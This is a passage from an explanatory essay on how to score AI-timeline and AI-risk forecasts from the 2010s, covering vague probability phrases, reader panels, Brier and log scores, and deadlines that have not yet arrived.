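Karnofsky noted that neither version of his 2016 definition strictly implies the other. A system that could do most jobs cheaply would meet the detailed version on the day it was ready, even if employers ignored it, whereas historians might need decades to agree that it had caused a transition. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood the scale of change it described unless they already knew the organisation's work. He thought this might be partly because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change.

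Cotra's version is the most demanding. The world economy grows by about 2 to 3% a year, and her version requires software that raises this tenfold, to 20 to 30%. At 20% the economy would double in less than four years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

The researcher Matthew Barnett used this definition to defend her. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the post, he wrote that a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for the event she had defined, and that his own median was about 2045. Two months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander praised much of her report but concluded that its headline forecast, which he described as an AGI timeline centred on the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible". They may disagree less than they seem to, because AI could match people at most intellectual work years before it could make the economy grow by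 20% a year.

Cotra's definition is hard to apply because it depends on what would happen if people used the software wherever it was profitable, which nobody can observe. A judge could instead use measured growth, such as whether the world economy doubles within four years. But slow adoption could then make her forecast look too early even if the software existed on time, and the judge should note this beside the result.

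Karnofsky later accepted a more literal test. The economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic about rapid change from AI, first described their disagreement in ordinary language and then dismissed his own description as "vague poetry". Under the literal wording in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output meets one of several numerical conditions, such as a fourfold rise in real output, by the end of 2044. Caplan himself decides whether a condition has plausibly been met. This is a weakness in the bet, but everyone knows in advance who the judge is.

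Another mistake is to replace the event that was forecast with a more convenient one. One commenter, comparing Cotra with Yudkowsky, tentatively guessed that Cotra's 2050 median for transformative AI implied a date of about 2056 for AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone. The six extra years are the commenter's forecast, so they shouldn't affect Cotra's score.

The estimates of ruin raise the same problem. Yudkowsky complained about probabilities of ruin *given* superintelligence. Carlsmith's 5% was the chance of a catastrophe by 2070, and it allowed for the possibility that nobody would build the dangerous systems by then, so the figure would be higher if it assumed they were built. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released.

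### Which day counts

Karnofsky published his 2016 forecast on 6 May, so "within the next 20 years" ends on 6 May 2036. Muehlhauser restated it as "by 2036", which some readers take to mean before the year begins and others before it ends. Scorers should use the original wording, because the difference of up to eight months could decide the result if the forecast event happened in the summer of 2036.

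The date of a forecast can be harder to determine. Yudkowsky counted only opinions from before ChatGPT's release, because the release had changed which views about AI drew contempt. The rule is sensible, but it left some awkward cases.

- In a post of December 2022, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Commenters first took this as coming after ChatGPT. Then somebody noticed that he was quoting himself from August.
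- Open Philanthropy published a report implying shorter timelines two months after ChatGPT came out. Someone who had worked on it said that the basic model had existed in a spreadsheet since December 2021.
- Ord's group drew their curves in 2017, but the public saw the dates only in December 2025.

The publication date is the right one for judging what Open Philanthropy told the public, so the report comes too late. The date of the spreadsheet is better for judging what its staff believed.

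In Karnofsky's August statement, 10% and 90% are the lowest and highest estimates from other people that he could sympathise with. His own estimate lay somewhere between them, so a judge who records "10–90%" as his forecast captures almost no information about it.

### Readers who don't know what happened

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it looked more probable beforehand than it did, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how probable various results of the trips were. When asked afterwards to recall their answers, the students tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to results they believed had happened.

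Hindsight bias can distort the scoring of a vague forecast in either direction. If the event happened, a friendly judge may decide that "a significant chance" must have meant 70%, while a hostile judge, thinking any sensible person would have seen it coming, may read it as 15%.

The dispute shows that people will judge a forecast before its outcome is known. As one commenter pointed out, neither AGI nor ruin had happened, so nobody could yet know whose probabilities were bad. But Yudkowsky called his 2021 critique of Cotra's report "clearly correct in retrospect", the researcher who had summarised Open Philanthropy's beliefs thought that it "looks great in retrospect" on timelines, and Ord judged that his group's dates had held up well. They were treating the rapid progress in AI since 2022 as though it were the outcome. That progress is a strong reason to expect AGI sooner than Cotra did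 in 2020, but another decade without AGI could reverse all three verdicts.

A judge can reduce the bias by getting the band from people with no stake in the result. About 30 readers would be enough for a rough figure. They should see the sentence, its date and the author's definition of the event, but not the author's name or which side the judge is on. Leaving out the three lowest and three highest answers gives the middle 80%, the range the quiz table uses.

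Hiding the outcome is harder, because everyone knows that AI has improved. One solution is to put the phrase in a similarly severe and strange forecast about another technology, one whose outcome the readers don't know. Severity and strangeness need to match because both affect how people read a phrase. Karnofsky's 2016 post has some candidates, such as his forecast that meat grown from stem cells had a 5% or lower chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. A language model is a poor substitute for these readers, because its training data will usually include what happened.

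The judge should also test the panel on phrases for which the author gave a number. Karnofsky wrote in November 2021 that he would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. Readers who saw only those words would probably put the chance of arrival well above 50%. Karnofsky explained that he normally means 60–65% by them, but had lowered the figure to 50% here because he thought such an extreme claim carried a burden of proof.

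The day after that post appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, commented that he would be "mildly surprised" if AI had not caused a point of no return by 2036. In his reply, Karnofsky treated this as a probability above 50%. If a panel's band does not include numbers like these, the judge should widen the bands for the author's other phrases.

A judge who has no panel, or no time to recruit one, can ask what the author would have written if he had believed a different probability. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that there was a "nontrivial likelihood", "at least 10%", of transformative AI by 2036. He would probably not have written "at least 10%" if he had thought it more likely than not, so 50% is a reasonable upper limit. The lower limit is the 10% he stated.

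### The same rules for Yudkowsky

Several commenters asked Yudkowsky his own questions. One, citing a bet and a remark on Twitter, claimed that Yudkowsky's median year for AI killing everyone had been between 2028 and 2030.

The bet was with Caplan, who paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky promised to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). The odds this implies depend on interest rates, because Yudkowsky would have the use of the money for 13 years, although the stakes look even and the commenter called it an even-odds bet. At a real interest rate of 2%, $100 grows to about $129 over 13 years, so the terms are fair to someone who gives the end of the world a 35% chance. At 5.5%, they are fair to someone who gives it no chance. Caplan thought he was mainly betting that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

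The event is also much narrower than the arrival of AGI, or even a takeover. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, or if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

The context makes the bet nearly useless as a forecast. In a comment under Caplan's post, Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and that he wanted to exploit this by having Caplan bet on the world's survival. He wrote that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He added that a world surviving until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for, which suggests he was worried but doesn't give a probability. A judge should record the bet but not score it.

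On 2 December 2022, two days after ChatGPT came out, Yudkowsky wrote that parents conceiving a child then "may have a fair chance" of the child living to see kindergarten. Such a child would start kindergarten in September 2028. The commenter took "a fair chance" to mean 50%, and called this a generous reading. On that reading, the median date for AI killing everyone is late 2028.

The surrounding words weaken this reading. Yudkowsky was trying to cool the excitement about ChatGPT, and guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly" long from there. In that setting "a fair chance" sounds like encouragement, and he could have meant a 70% chance of survival. But "may have" is a further hedge, and other readers could reasonably take the phrase to mean 30%. No quiz seems to have tested the phrase, so 25–75% is about the narrowest range a judge can defend. The chance of ruin by then has the same range,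 so the forecast no longer gives a median.

The commenter admitted that both statements were partly jokes, but also argued for scoring them because people who only joke shouldn't be judged more favorably than people who write 100-page reports. Somebody else objected that believing Yudkowsky had predicted something is neither a reward nor a punishment, since either he predicted it or he didn't. The objection is correct, because a judge who reads a joke as a forecast to punish its vagueness is no longer trying to find out what the author meant.

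The commenter's complaint still needs an answer, because vague writers do escape scoring. Yudkowsky replied that "I don't know" is better than a lot of wrong statements, and that he had told Cotra only that her premises were false and her timelines too long. But in a December 2021 essay on her report, he had acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". A judge can record that as an earlier date than Cotra's without assigning a year. If AGI arrives in 2032, Yudkowsky will have been right that her timelines were too long, but that won't show that he predicted 2032.

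Scoring only the statements somebody chose to quote is also unfair. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* presents evidence that Yudkowsky made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career, but an admirer could assemble a different list. The rules should therefore specify which statements to collect as well as how to read them. They could, for example, cover every dated statement about AI that each person published between 2010 and 2019. The judge should also report how many statements were too vague to score. Otherwise Karnofsky would be at a disadvantage for having published numbers. He remarked that very few people had contradicted him with statements as specific as his own, and he also named Kokotajlo as having been closer to the truth in their 2021 exchange.

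### Two forecasts with no number

Karnofsky's 2016 forecast came with a definition, but many statements from the 2010s use a probability word without defining it. For example, a 2017 report on existential risk, which the Future of Humanity Institute helped produce for Finland's foreign ministry, said many experts believed there was "a significant chance" of machine superintelligence within the next century. The report described superintelligence as a system that can outperform humans at all relevant intelligence tasks.

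The event is fairly clear, and "the next century" presumably ends in 2117, but it is less clear whose forecast this is. Strictly, the sentence is a claim about what experts believed in 2017, so it could be true even if superintelligence never arrives. To score it as a forecast, a judge has to assume the authors agreed with those experts. But the authors also warned that expert surveys are small and unreliable, which suggests they agreed only in part.

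The report cites a survey that helps set the band. The median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040, and gave superintelligence a 75% chance of following within 30 years. Together these imply at least a 37.5% chance (0.5 × 75%) of superintelligence by 2070. If "a significant chance" summarized the survey, it meant about 40% or more. But the authors may have discounted the survey heavily, and someone who thought the chance was 10% could have chosen the same words.

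A commenter cited this report as evidence against Yudkowsky, since 2040 was only 23 years away in 2017. A publication with Oxford's involvement did present a shorter median to a government. But the median came from the surveyed experts, and treating it as the institute's own belief would be the same mistake as treating Cotra's report as the belief of everyone at Open Philanthropy.

Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute, made the other forecast in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. After reviewing similar surveys, he concluded that it may be reasonable to believe that human-level machine intelligence has "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and "a non-trivial chance" of arriving considerably sooner or much later. He added that superintelligence might follow fairly soon, and that outcomes as bad as human extinction may have a significant chance of occurring.

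Only the part about mid-century can be scored. The surveys Bostrom had worked on defined such a machine as one that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary worker, and the end of 2050 is a fair deadline for "mid-century". "Considerably sooner", "much later" and the clause about extinction have no dates. "A non-trivial chance" also covers both early and late arrival, so almost any result would fit it.

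Nothing in Bostrom's book supports giving him the 10% that Karnofsky attached to "nontrivial likelihood" two years later. An author's definition applies only to that author's own words, so a judge who uses it to score someone else is supplying a number the forecaster never gave.

Until somebody recruits a panel of readers, a judge could start from the following bands. Except for Karnofsky's lower limit, the edges are judgements about where each author would have switched to other words, such as "likely" or "probably" above the band and "a small chance" below it.

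| Forecast | Event | Runs out | Provisional band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016: "nontrivial likelihood" | Transformative AI, detailed version | 6 May 2036 | 10–50% |
| Finnish report, 2017: "a significant chance" | Superintelligence | End of 2117 | 10–70% |
| Bostrom, 2014: "a fairly sizeable chance" | Human-level machine intelligence | End of 2050 | 15–60% |
| Yudkowsky, 2022: "a fair chance" | A child conceived that December reaches kindergarten | September 2028 | 25–75% |

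## Computing a score from a range of readings or an open deadline

The Brier score is the squared difference between a single probability and the outcome, so a band of probabilities produces a range of scores.

### Scoring a band

If a forecaster calls an event "likely" and the judge reads the word as 55–85%, the judge calculates the score at both 55% and 85%.

| Outcome | Score at 55% | Score at 85% |
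|---|---|---|
| The event happened | (1 − 0.55)² = 0.2025 | (1 − 0.85)² = 0.0225 |
| It did not happen | (0 − 0.55)² = 0.3025 | (0 − 0.85)² = 0.7225 |

The forecast therefore scores between 0.0225 and 0.2025 if the event happened, and between 0.3025 and 0.7225 if it didn't. The judge should report the whole range. Using the midpoint of 70% would give a single score, 0.09 or 0.49, but it would be based on a probability the forecaster never stated.

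There is also a theoretical reason to avoid a single figure. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no single-number score is strictly proper for forecasts that state a lower and an upper probability. This means that no such score always makes stating the true limits the one best answer.

The range for "likely" still supports a verdict. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and "likely" beats that everywhere in its band if the event happened and loses everywhere if it didn't. The wider bands from the 2010s and early 2020s are less useful:

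| Forecast | Band | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, "nontrivial likelihood" | 10–50% | 0.25–0.81 | 0.01–0.25 |
| Finnish report, "a significant chance" | 10–70% | 0.09–0.81 | 0.01–0.49 |
| Bostrom, "a fairly sizeable chance" | 15–60% | 0.16–0.72 | 0.02–0.36 |
| Yudkowsky, "a fair chance" | 25–75% | 0.06–0.56 | 0.06–0.56 |

Only Karnofsky's range of scores stays on one side of 0.25 for each outcome. Yudkowsky's phrase gets the same range of scores whatever happens, so no outcome could show that it was a good or bad forecast.

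A band is more informative when the same person uses the same phrase many times. Suppose someone called ten events "likely" and seven of them happened. If the word meant 55% throughout, the average score is 0.7 × 0.2025 + 0.3 × 0.3025 = 0.2325. If it meant 85% throughout, the average is 0.7 × 0.0225 + 0.3 × 0.7225, also 0.2325. The best score in the band is 0.21, at 70%, so the average ranges from 0.21 to 0.2325.

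A careless judge could get a far wider range by choosing the number separately for each event. Reading "likely" as 85% for the seven successes and 55% for the three failures gives a score of 0.1065, and the reverse gives 0.3585. Either choice uses the outcome to decide what the word meant. Because people use words a little inconsistently, the reasonable range is slightly wider than 0.21 to 0.2325, but much narrower than this one.

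### Asking a panel what the words meant

A judge who has access to readers can score a statement using the probabilities they infer from it. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) developed a method for this in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* and tried it on 14 published documents. Nine were from Stratfor, a private intelligence company; three were from Jane's, a military publisher; and two were declassified US National Intelligence Estimates. In one document, Stratfor wrote that an Iranian cleric had "a fair chance" of entering the Assembly of Experts, the same phrase that Yudkowsky later used about kindergarten.

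The method has four steps:

1. Someone lists every event that the document forecasts without a condition, keeping close to the original wording.
2. Several readers study the document and write down the probability they think it gives each event, whatever they believe themselves. The judge averages their answers.
3. Other people, who have seen neither the document nor the readings, decide whether each event happened. They choose from five answers between "true" and "false", with "I don't know" in the middle.
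4. The judge scores the average readings as if the document had printed them.

For example, the 2007 estimate on Iraq said that Arab groups in Kirkuk "continue to resist violently" what they saw as Kurdish encroachment. Three readers put the chance that this would go on at 90%, 90% and 85%, an average of 88%. One rater was sure or tended to think that it had continued, and the other didn't know. Lehner and colleagues counted this as a "yes", so the Brier score is about (1 − 0.88)² = 0.014.

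The 14 documents contained 237 forecast events, and the raters settled the outcome of 187, of which 115 had happened and 72 had not. The average reading was 74% for events that happened and 52% for those that didn't. The documents were well calibrated. Across probability levels, the share of events that happened differed from the readings by about 11 percentage points on average. The average distance between a reading and the outcome looks poor, however, at 0.356, since always answering 50% would give 0.5.

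Lehner and colleagues attribute the difference to what the writers chose to publish. Writers leave out obvious forecasts and prefer to describe what they think will happen, so 61% of the average readings were between 70% and 90%. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster published only forecasts of 75%, the average distance from the outcome would be 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, slightly worse than the documents' figure. The same problem affects the Brier score, so a judge who collects quotable predictions about AI will learn more from their calibration than from their average score.

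The average distance has another fault, which Lehner and colleagues acknowledge. It isn't a proper score, so it rewards exaggeration.

They also checked whether readers had raised their readings for events they knew had happened, which was possible because readers saw eleven of the documents after the events. But the three documents that readers saw at the start of the forecast period were almost as well calibrated as the rest, with an average gap of 13 points against 12. This is only weakly reassuring, because those three documents covered different years and supplied just 52 scored forecasts.

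The raters also made mistakes. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. If each is right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so a is about 88%. Such errors push the share of events recorded as having happened towards 50%. If 75% of events really happened and raters are right 90% of the time, they will report that 70% happened (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). Correcting for this barely changed the calibration results.

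### What an average reading leaves out

The judge can average the readings and then score the average, or score each reading and then average the scores. The second method gives a higher score unless all the readers agree.

To see why, call the readings r₁ to rₙ, their average m, and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Each reader's error splits into two parts:

rᵢ − y = (m − y) + (rᵢ − m)

Squaring this and averaging over all readers gives

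average of (rᵢ − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (rᵢ − m)²

The cross term, 2(m − y) times the average of (rᵢ − m), is zero because the readings' differences from their average add up to zero. The last term is the variance of the readings. So the average score equals the score of the average reading plus the variance.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives this proof for groups of AI forecasters, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). The variance helps people who combine forecasts, because the group's average beats its typical member, but it is a drawback in a vague sentence, because each reader acts on only one reading.

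Take readings of 30%, 50% and 80% for an event that happened.

- Average score: (0.7² + 0.5² + 0.2²) / 3 = (0.49 + 0.25 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.26.
- Score of the average reading: the average is 53.3%, so the score is 0.467² = 0.218.
- Variance: (0.233² + 0.033² + 0.267²) / 3 = 0.042.

The two parts add up to 0.26. If the event had not happened, the average score would be 0.327, made up of 0.284 and the same 0.042.

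The variance therefore measures how much the vagueness worsens readers' average score, and the judge can calculate it before knowing the outcome. In Adam Kucharski's quiz, the standard deviation was 20.5 points for "realistic possibility" and 10.3 for "likely". Squaring these as fractions gives penalties of 0.042 and 0.011. A forecaster who knows that an event has a 70% chance expects to score only 0.04 better than one who answers 50%, so the vagueness of "realistic possibility" could cancel that whole advantage.

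The score of the average reading better measures the forecaster's judgement, since the forecaster presumably had one number in mind. The average score shows how well the sentence informed its readers.

### How much the panel's own beliefs matter

In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) applied the method to 99 forecasts from 41 US intelligence reports. At least two readers judged 83 of the forecasts, and in 22 of those the readings were 50 points or more apart. When two readers are at least 50 points apart, the variance of their readings is at least 0.25², or 0.0625. Stastny and Lehner suggest that the average is a fair account of what the report said when the readings cluster, but that the report did not really make a forecast when they scatter.

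They concluded that the reports were less accurate than a prediction market among intelligence analysts. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reanalysed the data and objected that the readings largely reflected the readers' own views. Each reader had given a personal forecast just before reading the report, and these forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the readings. The reports' average Brier score ran from 0.145 to 0.362 across the five readers, and the readers who forecast better themselves also produced better scores for the reports. Some of this gap may exist because the readers judged different questions, since the best reader judged 75 and the worst 33. Even so, the scores depended too much on the reader to be a fair test of the reports.

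This problem would be worse for AI, since almost everyone willing to read old forecasts about AGI has an opinion on it. The judge should ask readers what the words meant before asking what they believe, as Lehner and colleagues did with their last three documents. A larger panel also helps by reducing chance error, though it won't remove a bias that all its members share. With three readers and a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone typically puts the average reading off by about 12 points (20 / √3). With 30 readers, this falls to under 4.

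### Forecasts whose authors kept the numbers

The Canadian government has better evidence about its own analysts, because they recorded the number that each probability phrase stood for. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. Internal versions of the reports included a number out of ten beside each phrase, as in "very unlikely [1/10]".

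The average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who knew only how often the events happened overall, and gave that figure every time, would have scored 0.240. Mandel and Barnes split the score into the three parts described in the background section:

0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (miscalibration) = 0.074

The analysts were on the right side of 50% for 94% of the forecasts. Their main fault was underconfidence, because events they called probable happened more often than their numbers implied.

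These good results cover only the forecasts that could be scored. Of 2,315 unconditional forecasts, 372 had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Of the 1,943 with a number, about a fifth had an ambiguous outcome, usually because the forecast was imprecise. The average score rose but was still good when Mandel and Barnes treated the vague phrases as 50% (0.097) or gave the ambiguous outcomes partial credit of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 (0.090).

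A judge of AI forecasts can copy these tests, but shouldn't expect similar scores. In their commentary *Judging political judgment* (2014), Tetlock and Mellers point out that 96% of the Canadian forecasts ran for less than a year and that more than half of them scored 0 or 0.01, so many may have been easy. They add that judges should rate a question's difficulty before its outcome is known, since almost any question looks easy afterwards.

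### "At least 10%"

A one-sided claim such as "at least 10%" allows any probability from 10% to 100%. The score could therefore be anywhere from 0 to (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 if the event happens, and anywhere from 0.01 to 1 if it doesn't. These ranges are too wide to be useful.

A forecast of "at least 10%" can be tested by comparing it with a rival's lower forecast, such as 1%. If the event happens, the rival's Brier score is 0.99² = 0.98, while the first forecaster's is at most 0.81 (lower is better). The first forecaster gave the event at least ten times the probability that the rival did, whatever exact number they had in mind. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores better, with 0.0001 against at least 0.01.

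The event would be stronger evidence if it happened than if it didn't. If it happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by at least ten to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the rival by at least 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to one. One non-event is weak evidence, but many together can be strong. If both people had made the same pair of claims about 30 unrelated events and none had happened, that result would have had at most a 4% chance under the first forecaster's probabilities (0.9³⁰), compared with 74% under the rival's (0.99³⁰).

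Karnofsky's "at least 10%" for transformative AI by 2036 can count against people who said it was nearly impossible by then, but not against anyone who gave it 15%, because Karnofsky could also have meant 15%.

### Deadlines that have not arrived

Many forecasts about AI have a median year but no deadline. A judge can still score them using the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome so far, which is usually that the event has not happened.

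Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends before some patients have died. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) set out a general solution in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*. The judge combines all the forecast probability after the date observations end into a single outcome, "not yet", and then applies an ordinary proper score. Under the log score, if the event hasn't happened by that date, the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to "not yet".

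Take three people who, at the end of 2017, forecast when AGI would arrive. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each thought AGI had the same chance of arriving every year if it had not arrived already. The chance of no AGI after t years is then 0.5 raised to the power t / median, where the median is the forecaster's median number of years until AGI. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, t is 9.

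| Median in 2017 | Chance given to "not yet" after nine years | Log score so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5^(9/5) = 0.29 | −1.25 |
| 17 years | 0.5^(9/17) = 0.69 | −0.37 |
| 40 years | 0.5^(9/40) = 0.86 | −0.16 |

The 17-year median is the middle median from Toby Ord's group in Oxford. The 40-year forecaster gave what has happened so far only 0.856 / 0.693 = 1.23 times the probability that the 17-year forecaster did. Someone who trusted the two equally in 2017 should now trust the 40-year forecaster slightly more, at about 55 to 45. The five-year forecaster gave what has happened so far about a third of the probability that the 40-year forecaster did, so a judge can already mark down the shortest timelines.

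If AGI doesn't arrive, it will take decades to distinguish the 17-year forecaster from the 40-year forecaster. The 40-year forecaster gave three times as much probability as the 17-year forecaster to AGI not arriving within 47 years, and ten times as much to it not arriving within 98. An arrival in 2027 would also be weak evidence, because the 17-year forecaster gave that year a 2.8% chance and the 40-year forecaster 1.5%, a ratio of 1.9 in the other direction.

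Constant risk is also unrealistic, and most people's curves rise before they fall. Someone with a 17-year median might have put only a 15% total chance on the first nine years, and someone with a 40-year median might have put 8% on them. The ratio would then be 0.92 / 0.85, or 1.08. A judge who has only a median has to assume a curve, and the ratio depends on which curve they choose.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) worked on flood and wind warnings for Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. Their paper, *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, shows how to score a median without a full probability curve. The penalty is half the time between the median and the event date, after replacing any date beyond the cut-off with the cut-off itself. Suppose the cut-off is the end of 2026 and there is no AGI by then. Among Ord's eight colleagues, the person whose median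 was 2024 gets a penalty of one year, which is half the two years between that median and the cut-off. The other seven, whose medians ranged from 2032 to 2079, all get zero. That is fair, because nothing has happened yet that bears on whether 2034 was a better median than 2079.

Taggart and colleagues prove that no such score exists for a mean, or "expected", arrival date, because the mean depends on how late the late arrivals are, and nobody can observe arrivals after the cut-off. Anyone who publishes a date should therefore say that it is a median.

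Open deadlines also let a forecaster whose event hasn't happened ask people to "wait a bit longer", an excuse that Tetlock and Mellers describe. The excuse is sometimes right, but scoring "not yet" every year penalizes it, since each year without the event lowers the score of someone who expected it soon.

### Scoring the inputs to a forecast

Some forecasts come from a model with several inputs, which a judge can check long before the predicted event. One example is the "biological anchors" model in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report. It estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, using comparisons such as the computation done by a human brain, and how fast the available computing power would grow. It then calculated the date from these two estimates.

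In a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander checked the growth figures using a 2025 report card by John Crox. The report card compared Tom Davidson's later version of the model with data from the research group Epoch AI. The numbers below are yearly multiples, so 1.3 means growth of 30% a year. The forecast for physical computing power follows from the other two figures.

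| Input | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing power per training run | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress (better use of the same computing power) | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective computing power, the product of the two | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but she left out the growing length of training runs and was far off on algorithmic progress. Because the inputs multiply, counting how many she got right would be misleading. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 3 (10.7 / 3.6) each year, which compounds to roughly 230 after five years. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounted for about three-quarters of that error.

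To illustrate roughly how this affects a date, suppose AGI needed a trillion times more effective computing power than was available in 2020. Reaching that would take about 22 years if computing power grew 3.6 times a year, and about 12 years if it grew 10.7 times a year. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the model's median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the input she had thought about least. Her main source was a paper in which the computation needed for an image-recognition task halved every 16 months, a 68% annual gain in efficiency. She gave reasons for assuming slower progress, but using the paper's rate would have raised effective growth only to about 4.7 times a year, so most of the error came from relying on that task. Alexander explains that progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most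 of the improvements, than at the frontier.

The later estimates are uncertain too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that put algorithmic progress at roughly three to four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, based on how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing model falls. That measure includes improvements made after the main training, so it isn't quite what Cotra forecast. Her figure was too low by all of these estimates, but the size of her error depends on which one the judge chooses.

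Nobody can yet check the most important input, which is how much computing power AGI needs. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, by Alexander, passes on a reader's doubt about it. Cotra estimated how far the AI algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about AI in 2020.

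*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects scoring by inputs altogether. It argues that "the proof of a forecast is in whether it was correct", and that Cotra's wasn't. It also attacks Alexander's point that the model's most extreme assumptions hardly mattered because they cancelled out. It compares the model to an economist's growth forecast that includes the return of Christ at one end and the arrival of aliens at the other, and argues that a sensible figure in the middle would not restore anyone's confidence in the economist.

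The post is right that good inputs can't make up for a wrong date, but its verdict on the date was premature because AGI had not yet arrived. Scoring the inputs can show why a forecast is going wrong, years before the deadline. But a defender can always find some inputs that held up, so the judge should list all the inputs beforehand and report every one, including those that nobody can check. The main forecast still gets its own score. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as forecasters now typically expect. If those forecasters are right, the model's log score will be worse than ln 0.1, or −2.3.

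### How many forecasts a judge needs

Few people made enough predictions about AI in the 2010s for their average score to be reliable. Suppose a forecaster says 70% every time and is perfectly calibrated. Each forecast scores 0.09 with probability 0.7 and 0.49 with probability 0.3, so the average is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.18. Over ten forecasts, chance typically moves the average by 0.18 / √10, or 0.06, which is more than the forecaster's 0.04 advantage over always saying 50%. The advantage reaches twice the typical error after about 84 forecasts.

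Calibration is even harder to measure. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) derives formulas for how much chance moves each part of the Brier score. For example, if a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten forecasts of 70%, the share that comes true usually won't be exactly 70%. The expected squared gap is 0.7 × 0.3 / 10, or 0.021, which is larger than the 0.016 that Mandel and Barnes measured for the Canadian analysts. The 187 forecasts in Lehner and colleagues' study had a calibration index of 0.018, and by the same reasoning about half of that could be due to chance.

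These figures assume that the events are independent, and events in AI usually aren't. Milestones in test scores, company revenue and automated programming all tend to arrive early if progress is fast and late if it is slow. If each pair of ten events has a correlation of 0.5, the ten carry about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent events. Someone who was right about ten AI milestones may therefore have been right only about the speed of progress.

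Always saying 50% is a fair baseline for evenly balanced questions, but not for rare events. If one warning in twenty comes true, someone who gives every warning a 5% chance averages 0.0475 without distinguishing between them, so a score of 0.05 on a list of possible AI disasters would be unimpressive. The most useful baseline for an old forecast is usually what other informed people were saying about the same event at the time, such as the median of a survey from that year.

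### "Impossible" under the log score

Scorers need to decide what probabilities words of certainty stand for before they start scoring. If "impossible" means 0% and the event happens, the log score is minus infinity, and no number of successful forecasts can make up for it.

Researchers usually avoid infinite scores by setting a floor. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), for example, changed answers of 0% and 100% to 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of floor can decide the result. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts. In nine, they give 90% to the outcome that occurs, and in the tenth, they call the outcome that occurs "impossible".

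| "Impossible" taken as | Average log score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.56 | 0.107 |
| 0.1% | −0.79 | 0.109 |
| 1 in a million | −1.48 | 0.109 |

Someone who always says 50% gets an average log score of −0.69. This forecaster's average log score is better than that with a floor of 1% and worse with a floor of 0.1%. The Brier score is nearly the same with either floor.

The judge should therefore fix the floor in advance and base it on how people use the words. In Kucharski's quiz, half of the volunteers read "will happen" as 100%, but a tenth put it at 91% or lower. By symmetry, a reasonable range for "will never happen" might be 0.1% to 9%. If the event happens, the forecast's log score is between −6.9 and −2.4. A forecaster who wrote "the probability is zero" gave a number, so this range doesn't apply, though the judge may want to show the result with and without a floor.

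## AI forecasts of the 2010s that have been scored

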